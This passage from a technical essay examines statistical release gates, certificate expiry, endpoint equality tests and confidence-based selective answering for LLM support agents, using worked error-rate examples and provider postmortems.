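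| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 30 | 56.3% | 52.7% | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| None | 50 | 67.9% | 60.7% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| None | 100 | 76.6% | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 30 | 82.3% | 78.9% | 19.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 points better | 50 | 89.7% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 points better | 100 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
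| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AGO made fewer unsafe promotions than the naive rule at every test size, but it raised more false alarms. With 200 cases, it promoted 22.2% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% for the naive rule. It reviewed or blocked 23.8% of the unchanged versions, compared with 17.9% for the naive rule. Its throughput, the share of better versions promoted, was slightly lower.

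Most of the protection seems to come from strictness. By a normal approximation, a naive rule with a two-point margin would promote about 22% of the worse versions and 74% of the unchanged ones with 200 cases, which is close to AGO's result. The balanced profile is consistent with this, since it promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, sometimes more than the naive rule. This is expected because a regression risk of 0.5 corresponds roughly to an observed drop of three points, which is where the naive rule also stops promoting. AGO's main addition is the choice between review and block, which lets a team reject only the clear cases outright.

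The simulation drew the old and new results independently, so it doesn't show what a paired comparison could achieve. Zeloni and colleagues leave a paired version to future work. They argue that treating two runs on the same questions as independent is cautious, because it overstates the uncertainty and pushes the gate towards review and block. It does overstate the uncertainty for the decision-grade profile. But the extra uncertainty also makes it harder for ρ to reach 0.8, so some clear declines would go to review instead of being blocked.

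### When the evidence is inconclusive

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing tool, calculates a 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate. It returns "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the pass mark, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In Bhardwaj's example, the pass mark is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its trials. With 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 100 trials, but with 200 the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

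On a small test, nearly every result can be inconclusive. With 50 questions and a 90% pass mark, this rule passes only a perfect score and fails only scores of 40 or lower. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would receive "inconclusive" in 92% of tests, and one with a rate of 85% would receive it in 79%. That verdict accurately reflects the limited evidence, but the team still has to decide whether to ship.

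AgentAssay sends inconclusive versions to a person. It gives them exit code 2, which a team can configure as a warning that doesn't stop the build, but this lets inconclusive versions pass. In ease.ml/ci, a condition can be true, false or unknown, and the user decides in advance whether unknown counts as a fail, which avoids false passes, or as a pass, which avoids false blocks. Manual review is useful if the reviewer reads the failed answers, but a reviewer who sees only the same percentage has no more evidence than was used in the automated check.

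The other option is to collect more evidence until the answer is clear. AgentAssay does this with Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. After each trial, it updates a running total that compares how well two success rates, such as 90% and 80%, explain the results. With these rates, each success lowers the total by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail.

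Bhardwaj says this takes an average of 52 trials for a 90% agent and 34 for an 80% agent, but his own formulas give about 54 for both. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100, so the saving is still close to half.

His experiments don't show how well the gate catches a real decline, because every model passed every trial. That is why ordinary pass/fail testing had a detection rate of zero in the report, while "behavioural fingerprints" reached 86%. A fingerprint summarizes features such as the tools an agent used, the number of steps and the length of its output. It can detect that an agent behaves differently, but the new behaviour may be just as good, so a changed fingerprint is a better reason to investigate a release than to block it.

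Huo and colleagues point to another approach that needs no answer key, which is to test relations that should hold between outputs. For instance, changing the order of the documents an agent retrieves shouldn't change the refund it offers. They conclude that no framework yet manages all the sources of variation in an agent, from its prompts and memory to the outside systems it uses.

### Retries

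Programmers often rerun a failed test to see whether the failure was a fluke. For a release gate, this raises the risk of a false pass. An 85% agent has an 11% chance of passing one test of 50 questions. With five independent attempts on fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is

$$1-(1-0.112)^5 = 0.448$$

or about 45%. The team can keep the extra evidence without this problem by adding the results together. On all 250 questions, the agent would need 226 correct answers, and its chance of passing falls below 1%.

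Rerunning the *same* 50 questions is different, because any luck in the choice of questions carries over to every run. The score can change only on questions where the majority answer varies between runs. Suppose an agent always gets 44 of the 50 right and 3 wrong, and the majority answer on the last 3 is correct half the time. It needs two of those three to reach 46, so it has a 50% chance of passing each run and a 97% chance of passing at least one of five. An agent that always gets 43 right and 5 wrong can never score more than 45. A pass after several reruns therefore shows mainly that the agent was close to the mark on those questions.

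Rerunning the gate is harmless if a network failure prevented a verdict, because the rerun discards no evidence about quality. But Cohorte AI's TrustGate returns exit code 1 both for these failures and for low scores, so a pipeline that automatically reruns every code 1 would also give bad versions extra chances to pass.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a safety case to succeed in every repeated trial, whereas a retry needs only one success. A case that the agent gets right 80% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials but only a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. If an agent handles each of 50 cases correctly 98% of the time, it has a 0.6% chance of passing all five trials of every case.

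### How developers come to fit the test

A fixed set of questions becomes less informative as developers respond to its results. When the agent gets the billing question wrong, a developer may add "we charge at shipment" to its instructions. The score rises by one question, even if few customers ask it. An agent that gets 43 of 50 right can pass the gate after three such fixes, though its accuracy on other questions may not have changed.

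Developers can overfit to the test without seeing the questions. If they try 20 versions of a prompt and release the one that passes, they favour whichever version happens to suit those 50 questions. Each new attempt also builds on earlier results, so the final version is no longer independent of the test.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a permanent test case for every failure that developers have repaired, and forbids dropping a failing case to make a build pass. This is a good way to stop old mistakes from returning. But developers have worked on these cases, so the success rate on them doesn't estimate accuracy for customers. To measure that, a team also needs a separate sample hidden from developers.

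Renggli and colleagues calculate how large the hidden sample must be if a team wants to reuse it. For a single test, with an error tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, their basic formula is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

If developers test H versions and learn none of the results, δ becomes δ/H. If they learn after each test whether the version passed, there are 2^H possible sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different next version. The formula then has to use δ/2^H. For 32 versions and a failure probability of 0.01%, the sample sizes are:

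| Use of the question set | Accuracy within 5 points | Accuracy within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,843 | 46,052 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from developers | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail shown each time | 6,279 | 156,956 |

As a compromise, developers can see each result, but the team replaces the question set as soon as a version passes. Until then, developers can have seen only failures, so the sample can be as small as if the results were hidden. The system raises an alarm when a set is used up, and developers can then use the old questions in their own work.

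These worst-case figures assume a developer who exploits every signal, so ordinary work may do less damage. But they also assume that the gate reveals only pass or fail, while TrustGate also prints the exact reliability level, which reveals much more. By the same counting argument, releasing 32 exact scores requires about 74,000 questions for an accuracy within five points.

Labelling can take much less work when versions are similar. If the new version changes at most 10% of the predictions, a reviewer needs to label only the questions on which the two versions differ. For a comparison accurate to one point, Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,188 labels per version, or about three hours at five seconds per label. They built their system for classifiers, whose predictions are easy to compare. For a support agent, the team would first have to group replies with the same meaning,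 and any grouping errors would carry over into the comparison.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) instead describes a way to limit what developers learn. Developers work freely with one set of data and can consult a second, hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If a version scores about the same on both sets, the algorithm only confirms this. Otherwise it returns the hidden-set score with random noise added. Developers who rarely overfit therefore learn very little about the hidden questions.

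The number of checks this allows grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times developers overfit grows no faster than the square of that size. These are growth rates, so they don't mean that a 50-question set remains reliable after developers overfit 2,500 times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter interface that returns only yes or no.

For a shop with steady traffic, the simplest remedy is to draw new questions for each important release. That removes the problem of reuse, but a 50-question test would still have the error rates in the first table.

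### Adding a small rollout

A canary release after the gate can catch some bad versions that pass it, especially if the pipeline automatically restores the old version when results get worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests 10% and explains that a version can do well on a curated test but fail on unusual real documents.

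The gate uses a few questions with checked answers, while the rollout covers many real questions that usually have no answer key. The rollout therefore relies on signals such as complaints, error messages and response times. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds alerts for data leaks and unusual patterns of tool use.

Suppose the shop receives 2,000 questions a day and sends 5% of them to the new agent for two days, 200 questions in all. An 85% agent would give about 30 wrong answers, compared with 600 if it handled every question over the same two days. If one customer in ten complains about a wrong answer, the shop can expect three complaints from this agent and one from a 95% agent. A rule that restores the old version after three complaints would remove the 85% agent about 58% of the time and the 95% agent about 8% of the time.

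The rollout, like the gate, can therefore pass bad agents and block good ones. If the two make errors independently, a bad agent passes both about 5% of the time, compared with 11% for the 50-question gate alone, and a good agent passes both about 82% of the time, compared with 90%. The gate also keeps most bad versions from reaching any customers.

The shop should compare the new and old agents over the same two days and assign customers to them at random. Otherwise a holiday sale could change the questions customers ask and make a good agent look worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the questions may keep changing during the comparison, and treats the length of the comparison and the margin for a rollback as settings to test by experiment.

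A rollback replaces the software but doesn't undo the actions the software has already taken. If the new agent sent 20 customers the wrong refund, restoring the old agent won't recover the money. The shop therefore has more reason to set a strict gate for agents that can make payments or cancel orders, or to require human approval for those actions during the rollout.

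## Whether a certificate still describes the running service

Once the rollout ends, every customer talks to the new agent, and the shop keeps the agent's certificate on file. The percentage on the certificate comes from a test run on particular days against a particular combination of parts. If one of those parts changes, the percentage may no longer be true, even though the certificate looks the same.

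### What a certificate refers to

As Mouzouni acknowledges, a reliability level belongs to a model with particular settings. A support agent has more parts that can change:

| Part of the tested service | Example of a change | Can the shop see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model but keeps its name | Often not |
| Hosting | The host uses quantization or sends requests to different servers | Rarely |
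| Prompt and sampling settings | A developer edits the prompt, or the provider changes a default | Its own edits, yes |
| Tools | The payment service starts reporting amounts in cents | If the supplier announces it |
| Documents | A colleague adds a help page | Yes |
| Customers' questions | The shop starts selling subscriptions | Only by reading the logs |

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

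Mouzouni's GPT-5 mini result is weak evidence that settings matter, because he never ran the model with extended reasoning switched on. Comparing it with GPT-4.1 therefore can't separate the effect of the setting from the difference between the models. The preprint also gives GPT-5 mini an average of 2.43 answers per set on HumanEval, which is impossible as described, because every program counts as either "pass" or "fail" and a set can therefore contain at most two answers.

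Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a cleaner example. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Users complained that the agent seemed less capable, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The underlying models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept their names throughout, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected. The change would have made a certificate for Claude Code at default settings inaccurate, but not one for Opus 4.6 through the API.

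### When a new document hides the right one

Retrievers rank documents against each other, so a new document can push down an old one even if nobody changes the retriever's code. Cohorte AI overlooks this when it claims that a retriever's certificate survives document changes.

Suppose the shop's retriever passes the three best-matching help pages to the language model. For the question "When will you charge my card?", the similarity scores are 0.86 for a page on card security, 0.84 for a checkout guide and 0.81 for the payment policy. Only the payment policy contains the answer. A colleague then adds a page about gift cards, which scores 0.83. The payment policy falls to fourth place, so the retriever no longer passes it to the model.

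If the retriever found the right page for 48 of 50 calibration questions, its level was 48/51, or 94.1%. If the gift-card page displaces the right page on five of those 48, the level falls to 43/51, or 84.3%.

An edit can also change the correct answer without changing the ranking. If the shop decides to charge at purchase and updates the payment policy, the retriever still finds the right page. But the answer key for the whole agent still lists "at shipment", so a rerun would mark the new, correct answer wrong. Cohorte AI's statement is safe only for edits that change neither the ranking nor the answers, such as fixing a spelling mistake.

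Most retrievers always return the same pages for the same question and index. So after each update, the shop can run each stored question through the retriever once, without a vote, and review only the questions whose pages have changed.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Their first draft reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number on the list was prime, so a model that had only changed its usual guess from "prime" to "composite" would have produced much the same result. When they added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An unbalanced set of questions can distort a rerun as well as a first test, in this case by exaggerating the change.

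Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers behind Claude. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse replies. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A configuration mistake on 25 August put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and syntax errors into code. A compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

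The effects varied by platform. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A test of Sonnet 4 on Bedrock would have been a poor guide to its behavior on Anthropic's own API, so a certificate should name the platform as well as the model.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led to an investigation in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had identified the root causes. A shop that waited for such a notice before retesting would have relied on an outdated certificate for weeks.

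TrustGate would also have trouble detecting an intermittent fault because it takes a majority vote over repeated answers. Suppose a healthy server always answers the billing question correctly, a misconfigured one is wrong half the time, and 16% of requests go to misconfigured servers. A customer who asks once gets a wrong answer 8% of the time. If each of the ten test requests independently has the same risk, the majority answer is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, so the reliability level hardly changes. The share of individual replies that are correct would reveal the fault.

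The April 2026 postmortem describes a bug that no list of single questions would trigger. From 26 March to 10 April, Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. TrustGate would not trigger this bug because it sends separate requests and never leaves a session idle.

On 16 April, after several weeks of testing, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Those tests had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points, and the versions with and without the instruction differ in correctness on 10% of questions, the paired formula from the previous section requires about 860 questions to detect it.

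Users can sometimes find such changes in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. According to InfoQ, the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. Her method can be used without knowing the correct answers, but a change in behaviour isn't enough to determine how many more results are wrong.

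### One model, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host the model, and their versions may behave differently. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, published a set of checks for such hosts alongside Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the unusual benchmark scores users had reported. It then found that its own API and a third-party API performed very differently on another benchmark, and concluded from further tests that such differences were widespread.

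An earlier Moonshot tool examines *tool calls*, a model's structured requests for another program to act. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test replays a fixed set of conversations on a host's endpoint and compares the endpoint's decisions with those of Moonshot's API. The full set has 4,000 requests, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*.

In results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counts 1,958 tool calls from the company's standard API, 1,984 from its faster Turbo version and 1,703 from the host Fireworks, with 4,000 requests to each. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 90 calls, so the Turbo result is consistent with ordinary variation but the Fireworks result isn't. A format check alone would have missed this difference, because every call from all three services had a valid format.

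These counts measure similarity to Moonshot's API, not how often Fireworks was wrong. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, but the tools are open source, so others can repeat the comparison. Moonshot's newer checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is too slow to run after every software change but feasible when a team selects a host.

Correct weights aren't enough for correct behaviour. A model also needs a suitable *chat template*, the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, advises Kimi K2 users in *Chasing 100% Accuracy* to choose copies of the model with an updated template.

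### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A team can test whether a service has changed without deciding which answers are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares replies to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted reference copy of the model, to test whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

The test needs a measure k of how similar two replies are. Theirs compares replies position by position and gives a higher value when fewer characters differ. With x and x′ for independent reference replies and y and y′ for independent API replies, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

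$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each set of replies with similarity between the sets. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, "yes" and "no", and the similarity function k is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. If the reference returns "yes" 90% of the time and the API 70%, two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two API replies with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.66. The squared MMD is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if both returned "yes" equally often.

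Samples from identical models rarely give a value of exactly zero, so the tester mixes the two sets of replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the value, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

The method had a median *power* (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across a range of distortions, using an average of ten replies per prompt. At that rate, a test with 25 prompts would send 250 requests to the API. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

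A company that rents a closed model has no trusted copy of it, but can use old replies as the reference. If the shop keeps the ten replies to each calibration question, it can send the same 50 questions again a month later with the same settings, which takes 500 requests and no human review. Comparing the two sets of replies can show that the service has changed since certification, but not that it was good to begin with.

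A changed distribution may also be harmless. If the provider makes the model greet customers more warmly, the test may raise an alarm even though every answer is still correct. The test may miss new errors on refund questions if its prompts cover only shipping. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the choice of tools instead of the wording, which removes some irrelevant differences.

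The test is weakest when only some requests go to another model. If an endpoint sends a share ρ of its requests to that model, the squared discrepancy is ρ² times what it would be if it sent them all. At 10%, the squared discrepancy falls to a hundredth of that value. In Anthropic's early routing error, which affected 0.8% of requests, it falls to less than a ten-thousandth.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies this situation on real endpoints. Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, so the researchers set each test's alarm threshold high enough to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, their adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test then had zero power to detect a 10% substitution, as did the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The rank-based test typically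 compares each API reply with about 100 from a local copy of the model, according to *DiFR* (2025). The equality test also had zero power in a separate check with ten replies per prompt, even when a quarter of the requests went to a substitute.

The paper's own method scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. It first chooses the temperature that best fits all the replies together, which absorbs most of the differences between honest hosts. Then it counts the replies that remain very surprising. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

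The method never detected a 10% substitution in one of the remaining settings, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous Qwen model, served on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The comparison with older tests comes from the company that designed the new one. An audit of 200 requests costs less than \$0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, but it requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

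### What a scheduled rerun can detect

An equality test can only show that something changed. To find out whether the answers got worse, the shop has to rerun questions that have checked answers. Cohorte AI recommends doing this on a schedule and gives a command that saves the new result to a file. The command doesn't include a pass mark or an earlier result to compare against, so a team using it has to add both.

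The comparison matters most, because an agent that falls from 97% to 92% would usually still pass a 90% gate.

Suppose the majority answer was right on 95% of customers' questions at certification, and each rerun uses fresh questions from the same pool. To keep false alarms below 5%, the shop raises an alarm at six or more wrong answers out of 50, or at 34 or more out of 500. The table shows how often each rerun raises an alarm:

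| True accuracy now | 50 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no change) | 4% | 5% |
| 92% | 21% | 86% |
| 90% | 38% | over 99% |
| 85% | 78% | over 99.9% |

For an 80% chance of an alarm, the drop has to be about ten points with 50 questions and just under three with 500. These figures assume that the shop knows the original 95% exactly. If the 95% came from a test of similar size, the drop has to be larger to give the same chance of an alarm.

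Reusing the original questions removes the random variation that comes from drawing new ones. Under McNemar's test, six answers changing from right to wrong are enough to show a significant decline if none improves. For an 80% chance of seeing at least six, the true drop in accuracy has to be about 15 percentage points with 50 questions, but only 1.6 points with 500. These figures are a best case because some majority answers also change by chance. If 10% of the answers change, counting both directions, a 500-question rerun needs a drop of about four points for the same chance of detecting a decline.

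Mouzouni suggests running the updated model on the fixed calibration set. This is a good way to detect changes in the service, but it can't detect changes in what customers ask. Suppose subscription questions grow to 10% of traffic, and the agent answers 40% of them correctly and 95% of everything else. Overall accuracy falls to 89.5%, but the agent still scores about 95% on the calibration set. To detect the change in demand, the shop also needs to test the agent on new questions from its logs.

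A rerun also has to reach the live service. Mouzouni's research code stores every API reply so that repeated runs are free and identical. A store like this that looks up replies by model name and question will return the old replies after a silent update, making the agent appear perfectly stable. If the shop sends the same 50 questions ten times each at midnight every Sunday, a dishonest host could also recognise the pattern and use its best model only for the test.

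### When a certificate should expire

Some events should end a certificate at once, while others call for a smaller check first:

| Event | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| It changes the model, prompt, settings, tools or host | Withdraw the certificate and run the full gate |
| It changes documents | Rerun the retriever on stored questions, update the answer key, and retest the whole agent if pages or answers changed |
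| An equality test raises an alarm, or the provider reports an incident | Rerun the 500 questions with checked answers |
| Customers start asking a new kind of question | Test that group separately and recalculate the overall figure |
| It notices no change | Let the certificate expire on a fixed date |

The fixed date matters because the shop can't see every change. How soon it should fall depends on how much harm a hidden decline would cause. At 2,000 questions a day, a five-point drop adds about 100 wrong answers daily if single replies decline as much as majority answers. A 500-question rerun almost always detects such a drop. With a rerun every 30 days, detection takes 15 days on average, and customers receive about 1,500 extra wrong answers in that time. Weekly reruns reduce that to about 350.

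Weekly reruns of 50 fresh questions catch the same drop after about 15 days on average, roughly as quickly as a monthly run of 500. They use fewer than half as many questions, but they raise about two false alarms a year, compared with about one every two years for the monthly run. An alarm from the weekly test should therefore trigger the 500-question test before anyone rolls back the agent.

Weekly or monthly tests don't reliably catch short faults. A fault at Anthropic corrupted some of Opus 4.1's output for four days, from 25 to 28 August 2025. A weekly test had about a 57% chance of falling within that period, and a monthly one about 13%. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A customer can approximate this by spreading its test questions over the whole week instead of sending them all at once.

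If a certificate expires but nothing suggests a decline in reliability, the shop can leave the agent running and stop attaching the old percentage to its answers until a new test is complete.

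## What reliability metadata can tell the user of a single response

A percentage attached to a live answer can describe either how the service did on an earlier test or the evidence for that particular answer. TrustGate's runtime wrapper offers both, but one takes far more resources than the other.

### One call and a fixed label

In *passthrough* mode, the wrapper calls the service once and attaches the certified reliability level to the reply. In Cohorte AI's sample code, a user asks "What is the treatment for X?" and the answer arrives with a `reliability_level` of 0.946. Every other answer will carry the same value, whether it concerns the common cold or a rare drug interaction, until the team runs a new certification.

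A program that accepts answers labelled 0.9 or higher will therefore accept all of them, and one that requires at least 0.95 will reject all of them. The label is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The 0.946 in the sample code matches Mouzouni's figure for GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, which wouldn't transfer to medical advice. Suppose a clinic tests its assistant on 500 real questions from its staff, collecting ten replies to each. The majority answer is right on 474 questions, so the reliability level is again 94.6%. On 400 of the questions all ten replies agreed, and the majority answer was right 98.5% of the time. On 30 questions exactly eight replies agreed, and the majority answer was right on only 21, or 70%. A doctor who sees 0.946 beside an answer can't know which group her question belongs to. She also receives a single reply, while the test scored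 the majority answer from ten.

### Ten calls and a measure of agreement

In *sampled* mode, the wrapper sends the live question K times and groups the replies. It returns a set of candidate answers and a `consensus` value, the share of replies that agree. For the same medical question, the sample code returns one candidate, "Aspirin + PCI" (PCI is a procedure that opens a blocked heart artery), with a consensus of 0.8.

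The user may learn little from the set beyond the consensus. If the wrapper follows the preprint and M\* is 1, the set looks the same whether all ten replies agreed or split four, three and three.

The consensus varies between questions, but a consensus of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. In the clinic's test, the corresponding figure was 70%. That estimate is rough because it comes from 30 questions, and its 95% lower confidence bound is 53.5%. To convert agreement into a probability, a team needs many checked questions at each level of agreement.

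Cohorte AI's configuration example for a custom service uses a price of \$0.03 per request. Passthrough then costs \$0.03 a question, and sampled mode with ten calls costs \$0.30 plus a small charge for the model that groups the replies. At 1,000 questions a day, passthrough costs \$30 and sampled mode costs \$300 before that charge. Mouzouni describes repeated sampling as a one-time evaluation cost. This is true of passthrough, but a team that wants evidence about each answer pays for repeated sampling on every question.

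### When all ten replies are wrong

According to Cohorte AI, an AI that gives the same answer nine times out of ten "is probably right". That held in the clinic's test, but only because the assistant did well on most questions.

Suppose the clinic changed its first-choice antibiotic last month and nobody updated the assistant's documents. When asked which drug to prescribe, the assistant names the old one ten times out of ten. The wrapper returns one candidate, a consensus of 1.0 and a reliability level of 0.946. Checked answers can expose such a stable hallucination during certification, but a live question has no checked answer, so the doctor could not tell from the metadata that the answer is wrong.

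Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled replies all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They then tested how well *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely replies spread across different meanings, separated errors from correct answers. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between replies, but only 0.36 to 0.54 (about chance or worse) on self-consistent errors.

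The low scores follow largely from the definition, since a measure of variation can't detect an error that doesn't vary. In nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, agreement will fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

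A second model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines disagreement between models with the variation within one model. On the question set AmbigQA, this raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.645 to 0.750, but for Gemma 2 9B only from 0.810 to 0.833. A second model wouldn't help the clinic if both models read the same outdated document.

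### How well confidence scores work

Agreement isn't the only signal available through an ordinary interface. A program can also ask the model how confident it is. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the two signals on 17 tasks with three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. They also tried a simple average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over models and tasks:

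| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 call | Agreement, 8 calls | Both, 2 calls | Both, 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two calls using both agreement and stated confidence did better than eight calls using agreement alone. With two calls, agreement only shows whether the replies match, and stated confidence helps distinguish between responses with the same result. At \$0.03 a call, the clinic would pay \$0.06 a question instead of \$0.30. The gain from further calls was modest outside mathematics.

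Even with an AUROC of 0.77, among the best figures, the wrong answer scores higher in about 23% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In law, the weakest subject, both signals with eight calls reached only 0.681. AUROC also measures only the order of the scores. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC, but its percentages would be useless as probabilities.

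Other tests rank the signals differently. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.76 when models assessed their own answers and 0.78 to 0.86 for methods that compare several replies. One of Gemini's self-assessments was worse than chance, with higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. An informal forum experiment with four commercial models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy, according to *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. Del and colleagues tested models with long reasoning, which may explain why stated confidence worked better in their tests. A signal that works for one model or subject may not work for another, so a team needs to measure it on its own questions.

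A model's record on similar questions can also indicate how reliable a response is. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains simple classifiers on this record together with several confidence scores. If the assistant had already failed several checked questions about antibiotics, the resulting score could fall even when all ten replies agreed.

### Answering some questions and referring the rest

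A confidence score becomes useful when a decision depends on it. In *selective answering*, the assistant answers if its score is above a cut-off and otherwise passes the question to a person. The clinic then wants to limit the error rate among the questions the assistant answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes CIC, a method that works with any uncertainty score. For each possible cut-off, CIC counts the errors among the calibration questions that the system would have answered and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off whose bound meets the target.

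For the clinic's 500 questions, with agreement as the score, the figures are:

| Replies that must agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| At least 9 | 450 | 10 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| At least 8 | 480 | 19 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Any number | 500 | 26 | 5.2% | 7.1% |

If the clinic's target error rate is 5%, it should require nine matching replies. Requiring eight would give an observed error rate of 4.0%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5%.

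Testing several cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the clinic should test them in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure. A bad cut-off can then get through only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This gives a finite-sample guarantee that in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole procedure, the chosen cut-off has a true error rate of 5% or less. The guarantee requires calibration questions that are independent draws from the same source as the live ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on held-out questions but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for the resulting error rate.

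At 1,000 questions a day, the assistant would answer about 900 and refer 100 to staff. Patients and doctors would receive about 20 wrong answers instead of 52. For most of those 20, all ten replies would agree, so a stricter cut-off couldn't remove them.

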